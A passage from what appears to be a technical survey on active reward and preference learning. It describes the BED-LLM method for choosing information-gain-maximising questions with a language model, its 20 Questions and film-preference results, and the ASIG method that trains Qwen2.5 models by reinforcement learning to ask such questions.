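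Better predictions also made little difference to behaviour. Zhou and Biyik used the learned rewards to train policies on recorded data, and on average the policies performed about equally well whichever active method had produced the reward. They performed as well as policies trained on the true reward, or slightly worse. This is a weak test of the rewards, though, because training on recordings of skilled behaviour can produce a good policy by imitation alone.

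Results were also mixed on three image tasks. The subspace filter performed about as well as an ensemble, and whether chosen questions beat random ones depended on the task. These runs started with 150 labelled comparisons instead of eight, because the program also had to adapt a large image network.

### Questions in words

A language model can ask about preferences directly instead of showing two options. For example, it might ask a person which kinds of film they avoid. The unknown is then no longer a list of weights but something like a paragraph describing the person's taste. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, estimate information gain for such questions by using the language model itself as the choice model. At each turn, the program does the following:

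1. It has the language model write a varied set of hypotheses, such as possible taste profiles, and discards those that do not fit the earlier answers.
2. It has the model propose several multiple-choice questions.
3. For every hypothesis and every question, it reads off the probability that the model gives to each answer, assuming the hypothesis is true.
4. It computes information gain from these probabilities, with all remaining hypotheses equally likely, and asks the question with the highest score.

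The calculation in the last step is the same as for sampled reward weights. Hartmann and colleagues, who reuse the method's settings, report 15 hypotheses and 15 candidate questions per turn, so each question the person sees requires 225 sets of answer probabilities.

Several older methods assume that a hypothesis fully determines the answer, which reduces information gain to predictive entropy. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the problem with this assumption using a question about ice cream in a conversation about films. Suppose there are four flavours, all equally popular whatever films people like. The predictive entropy is 2 bits, and learning the person's taste in films does not reduce it, so the information gain is zero. A yes-or-no question about violent films can have a predictive entropy of at most 1 bit. If half of the taste profiles imply yes and half imply no, each with 95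 percent reliability, the question's information gain is 0.714 bits, but a program that maximises predictive entropy would still ask about ice cream.

Including the second term costs nothing extra here, since both terms use the same probabilities.

#### Results on 20 Questions

Choudhury and colleagues tested the method mainly on the game 20 Questions, in which the program has to identify a hidden animal, celebrity or thing. Each category had 100 targets, and a second copy of the language model gave the answers. The table shows the percentage of games won, averaged over six language models.

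| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 86 | 74 | 52 |
| Predictive entropy only | 76 | 55 | 42 |
| Uncertainty measured over hypotheses instead of answers | 61 | 39 | 28 |
| Model picks the best candidate question by its own judgement | 50 | 35 | 30 |
| Model simply asks a question | 36 | 28 | 27 |
| Information gain without discarding hypotheses | 33 | 29 | 18 |

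Replacing information gain with predictive entropy lowered the success rate by 13 percentage points on average. Keeping hypotheses that contradicted earlier answers lowered it by 44 points, which was worse than not computing information gain at all. In one game, the model proposed Rosa Parks and Angela Davis after the answers had established that the target was male. As with neural rewards, the criterion is only useful if the set of candidates approximates the posterior reasonably well.

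The third row of the table uses the first form of information gain, the expected fall in the entropy of the hypotheses. The two forms are equal in theory but differ with a language model, because its probabilities for answers given a hypothesis do not match its probabilities for hypotheses given an answer. Choudhury and colleagues argue that the program should measure uncertainty over either the hypotheses or the answers, whichever are simpler. Here the answers are simpler, since a question has only a few of them, while there is no short list of all celebrities or taste profiles.

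The program drops any hypothesis that gave an earlier answer a probability below a threshold, which Hartmann and colleagues set to 0.2. This works well in this game because the answers are mostly reliable, but one wrong answer to a clear question can exclude the true hypothesis for the rest of the conversation. The program also resets the surviving hypotheses to equal weights, which discards the information that some of them predicted the answers much better than others.

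The test on preferences is closer to reward learning. Choudhury and colleagues wrote 200 profiles of film tastes and had a language model play each person. After up to five questions, the program recommended ten films, and the model playing the person rated them from 1 to 5. Information gain led to better ratings than simply letting the model ask questions, while predictive entropy brought no improvement. The benefit was clearest when the questions and answers came from different model families. This is encouraging because a real person's answers will not exactly match the questioning model's predictions either. However, no people took part in the study.

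#### Training a model to ask

All this computation happens while the person waits. Hartmann and colleagues move it into training, so the finished model asks a good question straight away. Their method, Amortised Sequential Information Gathering (ASIG), trains the model by reinforcement learning on 1,000 hidden targets from 20 categories. The model produces eight continuations from the same point in a game, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

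The reward has two parts. The first is the information gain of the next question, computed as in *BED-LLM*. The second covers the next three questions and gives 5 points for naming the target and −1 for each other question. Hartmann and colleagues include the second part because a model that only gathers information may never guess. They leave out information gain for the first half of training because the untrained model rarely guessed.

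They trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters and tested them on animals and plants, two categories not included in training. The smaller model more than doubled its success rate, while the larger one improved by only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. Both did better than the researchers' own implementation of BED-LLM on animals and worse on plants. The trained models were also 25 to 36 times faster, because they don't compute information gain during the game.

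On animals, the larger model did worse with BED-LLM than when it asked questions unaided. Choudhury and colleagues had found large improvements on animals with all six of their models, so the method's performance may depend heavily on the model or on implementation details.

Hartmann and colleagues then had the trained models play the doctor in a medical test, questioning a simulated patient before choosing a diagnosis or other answer. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.7 to 47.6 percent, and it committed to wrong answers less often. The larger model's accuracy barely changed, from 54.1 to 54.2 percent, and it committed to wrong answers slightly more often.

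Some of the improvement in 20 Questions may come from guessing earlier, since the smaller model made many more explicit guesses after training. Hartmann and colleagues did not train a model on the game's outcome alone, so it is unclear how much information gain contributed. They leave separating the two parts of the reward to future work. A model trained this way also keeps no explicit set of hypotheses while it plays, so it provides no estimate of the remaining uncertainty about the person.
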